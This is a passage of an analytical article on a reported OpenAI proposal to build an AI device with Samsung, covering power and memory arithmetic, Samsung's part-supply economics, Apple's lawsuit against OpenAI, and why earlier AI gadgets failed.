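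A device that acts before its owner asks has to watch or listen most of the time, which is hard on a battery. A hockey puck with a hole in the middle has a volume of about 100 cubic centimeters. If the battery fills a quarter of that, it holds roughly 15 watt-hours, somewhat less than the battery of a large phone. A camera, a fast processor and a Wi-Fi radio might together use 2 watts, while a microphone and a tiny chip that listens for speech might use a hundredth of a watt. The battery would last

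15 ÷ 2 = 7.5 hours

with everything on, and

15 ÷ 0.01 = 1,500 hours, or about two months,

with only the listening chip on. (The power figures are rough, and the speaker and moving parts would use more.) The usual solution is to leave the listening chip on and let it wake the rest when it detects something worth attention. Heat is another reason to do this, because a puck has little surface to lose it from and, unlike a server, can't have a noisy fan.

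The device can also run a small AI model itself. A model with 3 billion parameters takes up 1.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter. Phone memory can deliver about 70 GB per second, enough for the model to generate about 47 tokens per second. Such a model can set a timer or detect whether a remark was meant for the device, and it works without an internet connection. Rebooking a flight needs a much larger model, which has to run in a data center. Bloomberg's sources expect the speaker to use GPT-Live, OpenAI's voice model for ChatGPT.

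That makes a fast, constant connection essential. People in conversation usually answer each other within about a fifth of a second, and the device would use some of that time to send the sound to a data center and receive the reply, so OpenAI can't make these users wait for a free place on an accelerator.

How much the device filters before sending affects both privacy and the memory OpenAI needs. Google's Gemini models have used 32 tokens for each second of sound. At that rate, ten hours of household noise come to

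10 × 3,600 × 32 = 1.15 million tokens.

With a cache as compact as DeepSeek V3's, they would fill 81 GB of HBM. A million such devices would need 81 million GB, half as much as a gigawatt of Jalapeños holds. But if the device detected that people spoke for only two of those hours, and turned their speech into text at about 200 tokens a minute, it would send only 24,000 tokens, which need 1.7 GB. OpenAI could reduce this further by keeping old conversations on flash storage and loading only the relevant parts. The device also wouldn't send OpenAI the other eight hours of household noise, though the transcript would probably be more sensitive than the noise.

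Samsung's companies make almost everything on the list:

| Part | What it does | Samsung's business |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Shows the AI its surroundings | Image sensors; camera modules from Samsung Electro-Mechanics |
| Processor | Listens, filters and runs small models | Exynos chips; the foundry |
| DRAM and flash | Hold the small model and the owner's data | Samsung Electronics' memory division |
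| Battery | Powers the device away from a socket | Samsung SDI |
| Loudspeaker | Plays speech and music | Harman, the Samsung subsidiary behind JBL speakers |
| Screen, if it has one | Shows text and pictures | Samsung Display |
| HBM in the data center | Holds the large model and the conversations | Samsung Electronics' memory division |

A phone would bring Samsung more business than a screenless speaker, which needs less memory and no display, one of Samsung's most valuable components. Kuo expects the phone to use a custom processor from the Taiwanese company MediaTek, so Samsung wouldn't supply every part.

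### Partner or rival

An OpenAI phone would compete with Samsung's Galaxy phones whether or not Samsung helped. *OpenAI's smartphone could challenge Samsung Galaxy phones* (Shaik, 2026) presented it as a possible new rival to Samsung and Apple. Kuo has estimated shipments of up to 30 million units across 2027 and 2028, or up to 15 million a year on average. Samsung sells well over 200 million phones a year.

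If Samsung earned $50 on the parts in each OpenAI phone and $150 on each Galaxy (both figures are invented), selling the parts would increase its earnings as long as fewer than a third of OpenAI's buyers would otherwise have bought a Galaxy. Samsung sells about a fifth of the world's smartphones, so if OpenAI took customers from every brand in proportion to market share, Samsung would gain $50 and lose an average of $30 on each OpenAI phone.

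But that comparison matters only if Samsung could stop the phone by refusing, and it almost certainly couldn't. OpenAI could buy memory from SK hynix or Micron, camera sensors from Sony and screens from LG or a Chinese maker. Samsung would then lose the $30 anyway and earn nothing. Samsung has supplied a rival phone maker before. It made the main processors for Apple's first iPhones and has long sold Apple screens and memory, even while the two companies fought in court over phone patents.

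The sums are small in any case. At $50 a phone, 15 million phones would bring in $750 million a year, less than Samsung's chip division earned on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. As long as memory is scarce, Samsung can sell any chips OpenAI doesn't take to other buyers, so most of the real gain would come from screens and cameras.

Besides parts, Samsung would bring to a joint device a well-known brand, repair centers and agreements with phone companies in most of the world, which OpenAI would need years to build. In return, Samsung would get an early place in the market for whatever replaces the smartphone, if anything does. The danger for Samsung is that OpenAI would keep the relationship with the customer. If AI replaces apps, people may care which AI they have and hardly notice who made the device, and Samsung would become a supplier with thin margins.

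Samsung already has a milder version of this problem with Google. Galaxy phones run Google's Android, and most of their apps come from Google's store. A Google executive testified in 2023 that the company had agreed to pay Samsung $8 billion over four years, largely to make Google's search, assistant and app store the defaults on its devices. That averages $2 billion a year, well over twice the hypothetical income from OpenAI's phones. Google later began paying Samsung to install Gemini as well. The two companies have also been developing AI glasses together, so Altman was telling Samsung's presidents that he disliked a product their company was helping to develop.

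An American court ruled in September 2025 that Google may not make exclusive deals for Gemini, so Google can't simply forbid Samsung to work with OpenAI. Having OpenAI as an alternative could even help Samsung get better terms from Google. A ChatGPT feature on Galaxy phones would give Samsung nearly as much bargaining power as a joint device and cost much less.

Apple, a Samsung customer, is suing OpenAI. In July 2026 it accused OpenAI, io and two former Apple employees of a coordinated scheme to take its confidential information and speed up OpenAI's move into hardware, according to Law360's *Apple Sues OpenAI Over Alleged Trade Secret Theft*. Apple says the information covered suppliers, manufacturing and product development. OpenAI denies the allegations and told the court that it is building something entirely different from Apple's products.

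In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026) reports that the trial is due in July 2027. Miranda inferred from the dispute that Altman needs an ally against Apple. He may well need one, but the dispute also gives Samsung a reason to wait. If Samsung joined now, a court could delay the joint device, and Samsung would annoy Apple, which buys far more parts than OpenAI is likely to for years. Supplying OpenAI with standard parts would carry much less of that risk.

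### Why earlier AI devices failed

The closest precedent is the AI Pin from Humane, a startup founded by former Apple employees, with Altman among its investors. The Pin went on sale in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. It was a screenless badge with a camera, a microphone and a small laser that projected text onto the wearer's palm. Its answers were often wrong, and they were slow because it sent most questions to a data center. It also ran hot and had a short battery life. HP bought most of Humane's remaining assets for $116 million in February 2025, and the Pins lost nearly all their functions within days.

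The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld device from the same spring, was supposed to operate apps for its owner. At launch it worked with only a few, and unreliably. Enthusiasts soon got its software running on an ordinary Android phone, which made it hard to explain why anyone needed the device. The company survived, but the R1 never became popular.

AI models have improved enormously since 2024, and agents can now do much of what Rabbit promised, which removes the biggest cause of both failures. Heat and battery size still limit a small device, though a speaker that stays at home can spend much of its time on a charger. People also still need a reason to buy a second device when the same model runs on the phone they already own. Keverenge raised this objection to the OpenAI phone, since buyers could install ChatGPT on their next Galaxy, Pixel or iPhone.

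Amazon's Echo speakers sold in huge numbers, but people mostly used them for music, timers and the weather, which brought Amazon little income. A speaker that uses OpenAI's computing power every time someone talks to it could have the same problem, unless owners also pay for a subscription.

Samsung has a poor record with such products. It announced a smart speaker, the Galaxy Home, in 2018 and never put it on general sale. It first showed Ballie, a rolling home robot, in 2020 and later promised to start selling it in the summer of 2025 with Google's Gemini inside, but missed that date. Samsung's presidents could decide from this to avoid another attempt or to let OpenAI lead one.

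Smart glasses have sold better than Altman's unease might suggest. Google Glass flopped with consumers a decade ago, partly because people disliked facing a camera during a conversation. But Meta and the eyewear company EssilorLuxottica have since sold millions of pairs of Ray-Ban glasses with cameras and an AI assistant. They look like ordinary glasses and work as sunglasses and headphones even when the AI isn't useful. A screenless speaker can at least play music, but Humane's Pin had no comparable use apart from its AI.

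### Samsung's answer and the question of memory

Samsung doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the proposal, and Financial News reported no reply from the presidents. The topics Samsung gave for the session, such as the markets AI might create, were broad enough to include a device but didn't mention one.

No source connects the device with memory supply either, and the Financial News article doesn't mention memory. On the day of the meeting, Farooqui (2026) described Altman as the latest of many visitors seeking Samsung's chips in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman meets with 50 Samsung executives to discuss AI*, but this was an inference about the trip, made eleven days before anyone reported the proposal.

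Altman could still plausibly offer Samsung a share in a new product to make OpenAI a more important customer for memory. The offer would be weak leverage because OpenAI's devices could add little to Samsung's current profits. Samsung might value it more as insurance in case memory prices fall or people stop buying phones.

A successful phone would also make OpenAI's memory problem worse. Kuo expects it to use LPDDR6, a new low-power DRAM. If each phone had 16 GB (an assumption), 30 million of them would need

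30 million × 16 GB = 480 million GB.

At Micron's three-to-one ratio, the same wafers could yield 160 million GB of HBM, nearly enough for a gigawatt of Jalapeños. OpenAI would be buying this memory while other phone makers were already struggling with high prices, and most of it would sit idle in people's pockets for much of the day. Altman had complained about the same idleness in home computers. Samsung could ease the problem by supplying a joint device from the memory it sets aside for Galaxy phones, but no report says that either side has suggested this.
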